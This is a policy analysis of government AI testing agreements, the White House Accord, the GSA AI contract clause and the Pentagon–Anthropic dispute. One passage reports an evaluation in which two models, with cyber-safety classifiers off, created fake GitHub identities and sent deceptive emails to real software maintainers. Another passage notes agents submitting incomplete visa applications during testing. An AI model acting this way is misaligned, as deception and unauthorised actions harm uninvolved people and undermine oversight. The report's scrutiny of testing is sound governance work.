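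Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own employees. If that reading is right, the framework would touch on what a company does with a powerful model before anyone outside has it, which product testing normally misses. The preference for nearly finished models works against this. A tester who receives the final version has a good picture of what customers will get, but by then the developer has spent most of its money and has a launch date it wants to keep.

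The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan points out that this leaves out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. The exclusion may also hurt American companies that publish their weights, because customers could come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. The framework will probably also leave out many developers with less advanced systems.

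Reports differ on whether any company formally signed up. Nolan wrote that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements. Both could be true, since a company can tell officials it will take part without signing anything. Whether companies signed matters considerably to a government that wants to rely on the arrangement later.

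Mingyan Liu proposed two changes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. Her first proposal is to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Her second is to have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The first proposal would make the testing more independent, but the assessors would still examine a model's cyber capabilities and not the company behind it.

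### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed with the president on 29 September comes closer to an audit. The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (the administration's preferred term for AI) is one page long. It commits the signatories to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises as follows:

1. Internal controls cover each model both in training and in use. They track cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others, and stop a model from hacking or reaching systems that its developer did not mean it to reach.
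2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor assesses whether they operate properly.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The important addition is the external auditor, who would examine whether the company's own controls work, whereas CAISI's agreements and the June order are about what models can do. This is an audit as Brundage and colleagues define the word, and the companies promised it without a statute or contract clause requiring it. A supporter of voluntary agreements could reasonably ask what a contract condition would have added.

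An audit's value depends on its terms. According to the law firm's summary, the company picks the auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's own board, and no government body has a right to see the findings. The accord sets no minimum depth of access, so an AAL-1 audit might be enough. It provides no penalty for a signatory that does nothing, and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

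The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring flag as a possible antitrust problem. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between AI companies to slow development. A standard that a government writes for its own contracts would probably carry less antitrust risk than one that six competitors set together.

Officials followed up by meeting the signatories on 3 December and agreeing dates for the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls "nonbinding". By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. CNA quotes the White House as saying that by the same date the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet to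 review compliance.

The companies hire the auditor a month before the minimum standards have to be in place, which is odd because an auditor checks a company against a standard. This might be harmless if the auditor spends January planning, or useful if the auditor comments on a draft. But a company could also write its standards to fit what it knows the auditor will find. CNA's report of the meeting does not name an auditor or describe how the companies will choose one, so at the start of December there was no way to judge how independent the choice would be.

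The president's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may affect the case for voluntary agreements. The president announced it on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including model control and accountability, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Its charter also covers whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

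Clayton has made a similar point. MeriTalk reports that he cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing to explain why the force was considering mandatory reporting. So within three weeks of an accord based on self-policing, the official in charge of it was discussing at least one legal duty. This suggests that the agreements' own sponsors find them insufficient for dealing with incidents, though it doesn't refute the case for having them.

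### Britain, Australia and Canada

Britain has published memoranda of understanding on general cooperation with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). They are not legally binding, and testing is only part of each. The Anthropic memorandum is mostly about using AI in public services, but it also covers continued work with the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on capabilities and security risks. OpenAI's covers investment and public-sector adoption, and includes a promise to share more technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind's partnership with AISI is the most specific about research, and includes sharing proprietary models, data and ideas for joint projects.

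In these British texts, the same government and the same company discuss both sales and safety in one document. Britain could have made the sales conditional on safety but chose not to.

Australia's 2026 memorandum with Anthropic resembles the British ones on testing. The company is to share findings about new capabilities and risks with Australia's AI safety institute and take part in joint evaluations. Canada's best-known memorandum, signed with the Toronto developer Cohere in August 2025, is about using AI in the public service and building the domestic industry, so it is of little help to a government drafting a testing agreement. None of these documents gives a government a legal right to demand a model.

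Britain's institute nevertheless obtains serious access. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, giving the models internet access and turning off key cyber-safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real software. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents.

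A customer testing the normal product probably would not have discovered this, and the institute was willing to publish it. The test also affected people who had not agreed to be part of it, a drawback that is easy to forget. Nolan writes that the institute has since begun building new network controls and real-time monitoring. She reports no change to either model.

### What testing has changed in a release

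Evidence that developers give access is now plentiful. Evidence that access changed a model, or its release date, is much thinner.

The clearest example of a repair involves ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can operate a computer and was already on sale. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in it. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is about as well as voluntary testing can work, since the finding was serious and the company responded quickly without lawyers getting involved. But this was an easy case, because OpenAI wanted the flaws fixed as much as the government did. A finding that called for a three-month delay would strain the agreement more.

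The public record is less helpful for the large releases of 2026. In *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July, and that Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. There is no public information on what the testers found in either case or whether the companies changed anything.

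In the one case where a government plainly held up a frontier release, it used a legal power rather than a testing agreement. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. Anthropic had already had a testing agreement for nearly two years. The agreement arguably helped, since the two sides knew each other and could settle the matter quickly.

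Developers have also declined testing, or at least delayed it. After the first international AI safety summit, in November 2023, leading companies said they would let governments test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had yet to give Britain's institute that access. Access improved considerably afterwards, so the early refusals may have reflected unsettled procedures more than unwillingness. Still, during those months the British government could do little except ask again. More often, companies influence the terms of an agreement, as they did when the American window shrank from 90 days to 30.

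### How voluntary the agreements are

Critics with opposing views doubt that "voluntary" is the right word. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form". Tillipman argues this most fully, and says the compulsion comes from government purchasing.

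She asks why companies would welcome the June order when it cannot compel them. Within days, OpenAI said that it would comply, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic called it an important step. Part of her answer is political: the companies would help to write the terms, and a working voluntary scheme is the best argument against a mandatory one. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had already reported in May that sources at the companies spoke of cooperating to avoid "more draconian steps".

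She adds that these developers already sell to the government and want to sell more. The government is their largest potential customer, and it also writes the rules and decides who may compete. Every developer had also just seen what happened to Anthropic when it fell out with the Pentagon. Within days of the order, a presidential memorandum on national security directed defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies, including those that work only as subcontractors, that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. Declining a test might count as such conduct, and a supplier would be reluctant to risk it.

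The June order adds an incentive to take part in testing. It directs the civilian cybersecurity agency to help federal bodies, states and operators such as rural hospitals obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Participating developers may therefore find it easier to reach new customers.

Tillipman's account of why developers cooperate is persuasive, but it can't show how much of their cooperation is due to government purchasing. Developers also get free expert testing and some protection from blame if a model later causes harm. Britain is a much smaller customer than the United States, yet its institute still gets models with their safeguards off, which suggests that fear of losing contracts is not the only reason developers cooperate.

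Supporters prefer testing agreements because they avoid the friction of a contract condition, but if she is even partly right, the agreements would work partly because of the same purchasing power. That pressure would be weakest on a developer that needs no government business. It is also vague, so an official who receives a model two days before launch has no clause to cite. One remedy would be to require bidders for high-stakes contracts to have a testing agreement in force, with a minimum testing period and safeguards turned off on request. A developer would still negotiate the remaining terms with CAISI, but it would know in advance that refusing would make it ineligible for those contracts. However, the condition would cover only evaluation, and the auditors hired under the September accord would still not have to report to the buyer.

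## The case for keeping contract terms close to commercial practice

Many contractors would probably oppose even that condition. They argue that the government gets good software quickly because it buys what companies already sell to other customers, and that each special term reduces that advantage. A vendor that has to change its product, paperwork or supply chain for one customer will charge more or decline to bid.

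Federal policy currently favours keeping contract terms close to commercial practice. Executive Order 14275 told agencies to cut back their purchasing rules. Under Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, a memorandum from GSA's senior procurement official, a rule should generally survive only if it rests on a statute or executive order, is essential to sound procurement or follows the new model text for the Federal Acquisition Regulation. No statute requires audits of frontier developers, so supporters of an audit condition would need an executive order or a convincing argument that the government can't buy AI soundly without audits.

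The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of firms that sell commercial products and services to the government, argues that needless burdens drive companies out of the federal market. It says agencies then lose access to new technology, which leaves the government less secure. Contractors also complain that new terms duplicate rules they already follow, especially on cybersecurity.

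The coalition's most specific objection, in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), is that most contractors don't own or run the model they supply. They build another company's model into a product, or simply use it. Such a contractor cannot guarantee that the model is politically neutral, stop the developer's staff from reading what users type, or force the developer to disclose how the system reached an answer. If a contract makes it responsible for all three, it must either accept a risk it cannot manage or not bid.

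GSA's attempt to write standard AI terms is a good test of these objections because the agency published two drafts, took comments on both, and then issued a final text.

### The GSA clause from March to September

The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is part of GSA's own supplement to the FAR. GSA released a draft for its central catalogue on 6 March 2026 and a heavily revised draft on 17 June. It issued the final version on 28 September as a class deviation, which is a change to the agency's rulebook. Contracting officers can use a class deviation immediately, and it lasts until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new solicitations on 19 October. Officials may also add it to an existing contract, but Koses's memorandum requires "appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor must get something in return.

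The March terms below come from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Lawyers described the June draft in Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The fullest accounts of the final version are Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.

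| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Licence for any lawful purpose | Irrevocable for the length of the contract; the system may not refuse a request because of the company's discretionary policies | Narrower licence; the ban on refusals stays | No further change reported; the company keeps ownership of its models and earlier materials |
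| Foreign components | Complete ban | Preference for models that US-incorporated companies develop and run | Preference for US systems with protection against foreign-government control; disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
| Incident notice | Within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident, then daily updates | Within 72 hours, including incidents at third parties that handle government data | Within 72 hours, if the incident affects an LLM used in the contract and may affect government data; then daily updates |
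| Government testing | Automated tests at any time on the system as government users have it; the contractor supplies the tools | The right to test stays | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses |
| Notice of model changes | Within 7 days of identifying a change that weakens safeguards or increases bias; reasonable efforts to offer a successor 30 days before the old model goes (15 for minor versions) | No change reported | Within 7 days, for material changes that increase bias, weaken safeguards or degrade performance |
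| Flow-down | The contractor answers for its model supplier's compliance | Separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Proof of compliance | Existing commercial documents, on request | Exception for trade secrets | Flow-downs, subcontractors' attestations and records of due diligence |
| Suspension and termination | Suspension until the contractor fixes the problem; decommissioning costs after termination for breach of neutrality rules | Suspension until the contractor fixes the problem; notice and time to cure before termination; capped costs | Suspension at any time; decommissioning costs capped at 25% of the affected order |

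The clause became narrower overall but broader in its treatment of common software. The June draft exempted an LLM inside a common product such as a word processor. The final clause covers document and productivity tools if the LLM is a material feature, which could include the assistants that agencies get with their office software. Sellers can still argue that the assistant is incidental to the product, and contracting officers will have to decide.

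The March draft licence would have worked against safety. It barred the AI system from refusing requests on the basis of the developer's "discretionary policies", which may include a policy against helping with cyberattacks, though it did not require companies to retrain a model or alter its weights. The wording resembled the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) lists the ban on refusals among the terms that remained in June. Anyone who wants governments to write safety duties into contracts should expect some to write terms that weaken safeguards.

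### Who objected, and what GSA changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the main ones. Palantir, a data-analytics company, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule entirely. It argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule and that the terms were incompatible with customary practice in the commercial AI market. Palantir, whose platform offers other companies' models, also called it irrational to hold such platform providers responsible for systems they do not control.

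Nvidia objected that a company that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never see government data or know that an agency is using the model. Such a company cannot accept flow-down duties from a buyer it has never met, so Nvidia expected the draft to exclude open models from federal contracts. Microsoft had similar concerns about open and third-party models. The Professional Services Council (PSC 2026), a contractors' association, also considered the flow-down terms unworkable for open-weight developers, though it welcomed the narrower licence and the softer approach to foreign ownership. It asked GSA to phase in the new rules.

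The coalition thought the draft's phrase "processed by" an LLM was so vague that officials would insert the clause as a precaution, so it asked for a documented finding that the contract needed the clause. It also proposed a safe harbour for contractors whose model provider refuses to change its terms or disclose information, and a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts" for anything a contractor has to obtain from that provider. Many of its other comments concerned intellectual property. For example, the draft appeared to give the government ownership of model output that drew on a contractor's own database.

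Four civil-society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to the draft's "unbiased AI principles", which required models to be neutral and free of "ideological dogmas". They feared that officials could use such terms to put political pressure on vendors.

GSA accepted much of this. The final clause excludes a contractor's internal use of AI unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. Flow-down duties now apply wherever government data goes, as Nvidia had asked, and contractors keep ownership of their pre-existing materials even if they improve them during the contract. A single duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity replaced most of the neutrality wording. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center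 for Democracy and Technology called the result a significant improvement. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw several terms that could keep technology companies out of the public sector.

GSA held firm on other points. The prime contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause and must now use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, whereas the June draft required only "due diligence". Fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data, are exempt from the foreign-control flow-down, but ordinary open-weight models are not. The clause still overrides a company's commercial terms, which had been one of industry's main complaints.

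GSA wrote a clause that overrides vendors' default terms across its contracts, under a president who wants purchasing to be more commercial. An audit right in the same clause would also override a developer's standard terms. But GSA had to give up much of its first draft to get that clause, and it never proposed anything as intrusive as an audit of the developer.

### What the final clause lets the government check

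The main inspection right is to run automated assessments of the model. Under the process GSA described in March, the government would run its own benchmarks on the production system through tools the contractor supplied. It could share the results but would not have to reveal its questions, which would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass.

This right helps an agency as a customer by letting it test the model it uses without waiting for CAISI or relying on the company's published scores. But it gives the government less than even an AAL-1 audit would, because the tests run on the ordinary product with its safety filters on.

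A second set of terms helps an agency follow what the system did. The contractor must give the agency commercially reasonable means of human oversight, intervention and traceability. If the system works through intermediate steps, such as searching documents, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps, including through an "administrative audit trail", which is only a log of the agency's own use. MeriTalk notes that the contractor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

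The contractor can prove its own compliance largely with its subcontractors' attestations and records of how it vetted them. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), existing audit or certification materials may also support the vetting. A developer that already had a safety audit could perhaps submit the report, though the clause does not require an audit. A security certificate would be more suitable, because the vetting concerns a subcontractor's ability to handle government data.

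Only a few terms relate to the developer's safety practices. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model for accuracy, and must report changes that materially weaken its safeguards. The second duty is more relevant to safety, but the contractor has seven days to report a change, which in the March wording started when it identified the change. An agency could therefore use a weakened model for a week or more before hearing about it. None of the terms that Wiley, Mondaq and MeriTalk describe lets an outsider examine who approved a release, how the company protects its weights, what its unreleased models can do or whether it followed its own safety policy.

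GSA does ask for this kind of access elsewhere. In the same rulebook, a clause for some construction contracts lets government representatives inspect records, enter the contractor's facilities and interview all current and former employees about matters relevant to the contract. If the contractor doesn't comply, the contracting officer may hold back up to 10% of each payment. The same terms go into every subcontract. The clause is meant for checking costs, because the price depends on them, so it is no precedent for examining how a company manages risk. But it shows that GSA can write a strong inspection right when it thinks a contract needs one.

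### Whether the objections apply to a safety audit

The warning about price is plausible, but there is little evidence to test it. At the start of December, the GSA clause had been mandatory for only six weeks, which is too short to compare bids before and after. A safety audit would also create a different kind of cost. Many of GSA's terms create work on each contract, such as separating government data from other customers' data, logging who saw it and deleting it at the end, whereas one audit of a developer could serve every agency that uses its models. If a model reaches the government through 40 contracts and an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million a year, the cost is $25,000 per contract when all the buyers accept the same report. If each buyer insists on its own auditor and standard, the total rises to $40 million and the contractors' complaint is fully justified.

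Duplication is easier to deal with, and GSA found a reasonable method. An incident report filed under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, now satisfies the clause if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives it at the same time. An audit condition could likewise accept an audit under Illinois law, or one by the external auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord. The developer would have to agree to share the second kind of report, since under the accord it goes only to a committee of the company's board.

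The reseller objection is persuasive, and the final clause only partly addresses it. Legal 500 points out that a contractor that integrates a commercial model may still depend on the developer to learn about system changes and security incidents. A safety audit would make this problem worse if a reseller had to vouch for its findings. The reseller has no way to check how a frontier developer guards its weights, and a knowingly false statement could expose it to a claim under the False Claims Act.

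The government could avoid most of this by separating the developer's duties from the reseller's. CAISI or GSA would keep a list of developers with a current audit, and a reseller would only have to supply a model from a developer on the list. The auditor would deal directly with the developer, and the reseller would promise only what it can control, such as which version it installed. The contract should specify how long the reseller has to switch models if the developer drops off the list.

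A list would not solve the problem of open-weight models, where the warning about competition is strongest. An auditor can test such a model very thoroughly, because anyone who has the weights can run it without its filters. But the company that hosts the model for an agency often has no contract with the developer and cannot make the developer open its records. A strict condition covering the whole company would exclude the model unless its developer volunteered for an audit, and government business would move towards closed developers. Limiting the condition to high-stakes uses would still exclude some models from the most important contracts. Buyers could instead accept tests of the model alone when the weights are public, but this would leave the developer unexamined.

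Commercial practice is also less fixed than the argument implies. GSA already rewrites the standard agreements that come with commercial software. Its rules bar automatic renewals without the government's consent and prevent suppliers from unilaterally suspending the government's rights unless the contract allows it. Software companies often reserve a right to audit their customers for unlicensed use, and GSA makes the companies pay for those audits. Government buyers have altered commercial terms for years where they saw a clear public interest, and the market has adapted. The contractors are right that each change needs a good reason and precise wording.

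### Documentation duties for political neutrality

The federal government has already imposed documentation duties on model developers without a new statute, for a purpose that has little to do with safety. The executive order against "woke AI", signed in July 2025, directed agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles": a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and it should be neutral and not favour ideological dogmas.

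In December 2025, the White House budget office turned the principles into purchasing requirements in Memorandum M-26-04. At a minimum, agencies must obtain a model's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a technical summary of the system and its performance), guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that needs more can ask about training, evaluations and company-wide controls. The memorandum also tells agencies to put the principles into contracts, and the Energy Department's clause is one result. The Pentagon followed with contract templates in October 2026.

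GSA's drafts show how far such requests can go. In March the agency proposed that companies provide, on request, their methods of testing for breaches of the neutrality principles, the model's known biases and limitations, and information about its decision-making logic. The final clause dropped the list of principles, but contractors must still supply related documentation and testing methods if the government asks, according to Will. Within about 14 months, a requirement that began as a president's policy had extended to developers' internal testing without a vote in Congress.

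This removes one objection to audit conditions, that only a statute can make a model developer document how it tests its product. But it doesn't show that a similar clause could impose an audit. Large developers can easily meet the memorandum's basic requirements because they already publish system cards and usage policies, and the March draft called only for "existing commercial documentation". An audit would require them to create new evidence and show it to someone they don't control.

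The neutrality terms also show the risk of vague standards. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and feared that officials could use it as a pretext for refusing to work with a company whose content they disliked. Anex-Ries thought the final wording gave officials less room for this than the drafts, but still some. The same sentence of the clause also lists "safety", without defining it, followed by "other factors determined by the Government". An agency could use that language to run a serious test for cyberattack capabilities, or to punish a vendor it had fallen out with. A safety audit would need a published standard that both the company and the auditor could read in advance.

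It would also need a different kind of evidence. An agency can learn a lot about political bias by asking the finished product several thousand questions, since the person who receives a biased answer can see it. Those questions won't reveal whether a thief could copy the weights, whether managers overruled a safety team before a release, or what a model did inside the company during training. To find out, an independent auditor would have to see internal records, test versions that customers never receive, question staff, and return after major changes. M-26-04 and the GSA clause don't provide for any of this.

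GSA would also have to be careful about what form of proof it asks for, because its own rules, as set out by Koses, forbid it to require a certification from a contractor unless a federal statute on such certifications allows it. A clause that made each developer certify that its practices are safe could break those rules. Requiring the developer to admit an auditor and hand over the auditor's report would probably be legally safer, and the government would learn more from it.

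## The case for setting audit duties by legislation instead

A statute would remove the certification problem, because GSA's rules make an exception for certifications that Congress has authorised. More broadly, supporters of legislation think that rules for a whole industry should come from public law, which a legislature debates in the open and which stays in force until a later legislature votes to change it.

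Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the current American approach "regulation by contract". She argues that the rules for military AI increasingly come from agreements between the government and individual vendors, which were never designed to provide the accountability and durability of a statute. She discusses limits on how the armed forces use AI rather than audits of developers, but her main objections also apply to audit requirements set by contract.

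One objection to setting audit duties by contract is that a contract binds only the parties that sign it. Suppose the Pentagon negotiates an AAL-2 audit of one developer, then accepts a less rigorous AAL-1 audit of a rival to close the deal quickly. Both companies may sell similar models to hospitals and banks, whose patients and customers had no say in the difference. A third developer with no government business would not have to be audited at all.

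Another objection is that officials and company lawyers settle the terms without public debate. In a legislature, researchers, rival companies and civil-society groups can argue about how much of an audit report the public may read, and whether a small developer should face the same costs as a large one, before the rules bind anyone. This objection is strongest against individually negotiated deals. GSA's revisions to its standard AI clause show that purchasing rules can involve some public deliberation when an agency wants it.

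Contract terms also change with the administration. A cutback like the one under Executive Order 14275 could easily remove an audit condition that has no statute behind it. Tillipman points out that the government is removing standard purchasing rules while leaving more of AI governance to individual deals. Without those rules, more depends on what the two sides negotiate.

The main evidence for all these objections is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government used its position as a customer to try to remove safety restrictions.

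### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see what the military asked the model to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. The Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a security problem at the time. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it the agreement worth up to $200 million.

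In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy on 9 January 2026. Tillipman reports that Hegseth's memorandum gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. It also told officials to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. She reads this instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

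GSA's March draft extended the same idea to civilian agencies. Four civil-society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected in a joint comment (CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC, 2026). In a passage quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), they warned that innovators would struggle to comply because a model's training and safety protocols probably restrict many lawful purposes. Under such a term, a developer that wanted federal business would have to change its model's behavior or maintain a separate version for the government, though no legislature had voted on either.

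Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the last two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly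 on 26 February.

The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. GSA removed the company's models from USAi the same day, and the Treasury, the State Department and others cut off access within the week. Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against the company two days earlier, sent Amodei revised contract language and told him they were "very close".

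The Pentagon had serious reasons for wanting control. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) summarises its position as being that obeying the law is the government's job, so a vendor need not build its own view of the law into the product. Thayer (2026) defended that position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects when a supplier of mission-critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unelected, and a commander would have good reason to worry about a tool whose maker might object during an operation.

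To support this worry, Michael described a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Government lawyers added that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

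The incidents look weaker when examined in detail. Amodei had confirmed that he had no objection to the operation, and the health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, which Anthropic helped to adapt. The incidents might justify choosing another supplier, but they are much weaker grounds for ordering other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

### The OpenAI agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. According to Tillipman, the two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and Sam Altman later admitted that it was "rushed". OpenAI did not disclose the type of contract. The published wording permitted any lawful use and cited existing laws and policies on autonomous weapons, surveillance and intelligence.

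Anthropic reportedly asked for explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, whereas OpenAI agreed to limits that the government would interpret. If OpenAI and the Pentagon later disagreed about what the law allows, the Pentagon could act on its own reading and OpenAI would have to seek a remedy afterwards.

The terms then changed within days. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. On 2 March Altman posted an amendment that barred the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI added that defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services.

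Tillipman doubts the strength of this wording. If an analyst asks the system to map a foreign network and the results include the movements of several hundred Americans, the Pentagon could argue that this was not intentional surveillance. The disclosed terms do not define that phrase. Her larger complaint is that a chief executive was rewriting rules on military surveillance through social media posts, in response to a backlash and without formal review.

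OpenAI argues that its technical controls matter more than the contract. It runs the system in its own cloud deployment, monitors its use and can update the filters that block forbidden requests. Those controls could stop a prohibited use as it happens, which no contract term can do. But Hegseth favours models without such constraints in his memorandum, and Altman told employees he hoped good models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

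This kind of competition can also weaken audit conditions. If a department is in a hurry and one developer refuses an audit, officials may drop the requirement to keep that developer under consideration. A statutory duty would apply to all developers, and no single department could waive it to get a deal.

### Two courts, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it the chance to respond that due process requires.

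She also found that the designation broke the statute it relied on, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Congress wrote that law for cases in which an adversary might sabotage a national security system. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, but not order contractors to boycott that supplier in unrelated business. The secretary must also find in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and the record did not show that the Pentagon had considered any. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

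Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of these losses would have come from other companies choosing to leave, so the government's influence went far beyond its own purchases. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

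In the other case, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to pause the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

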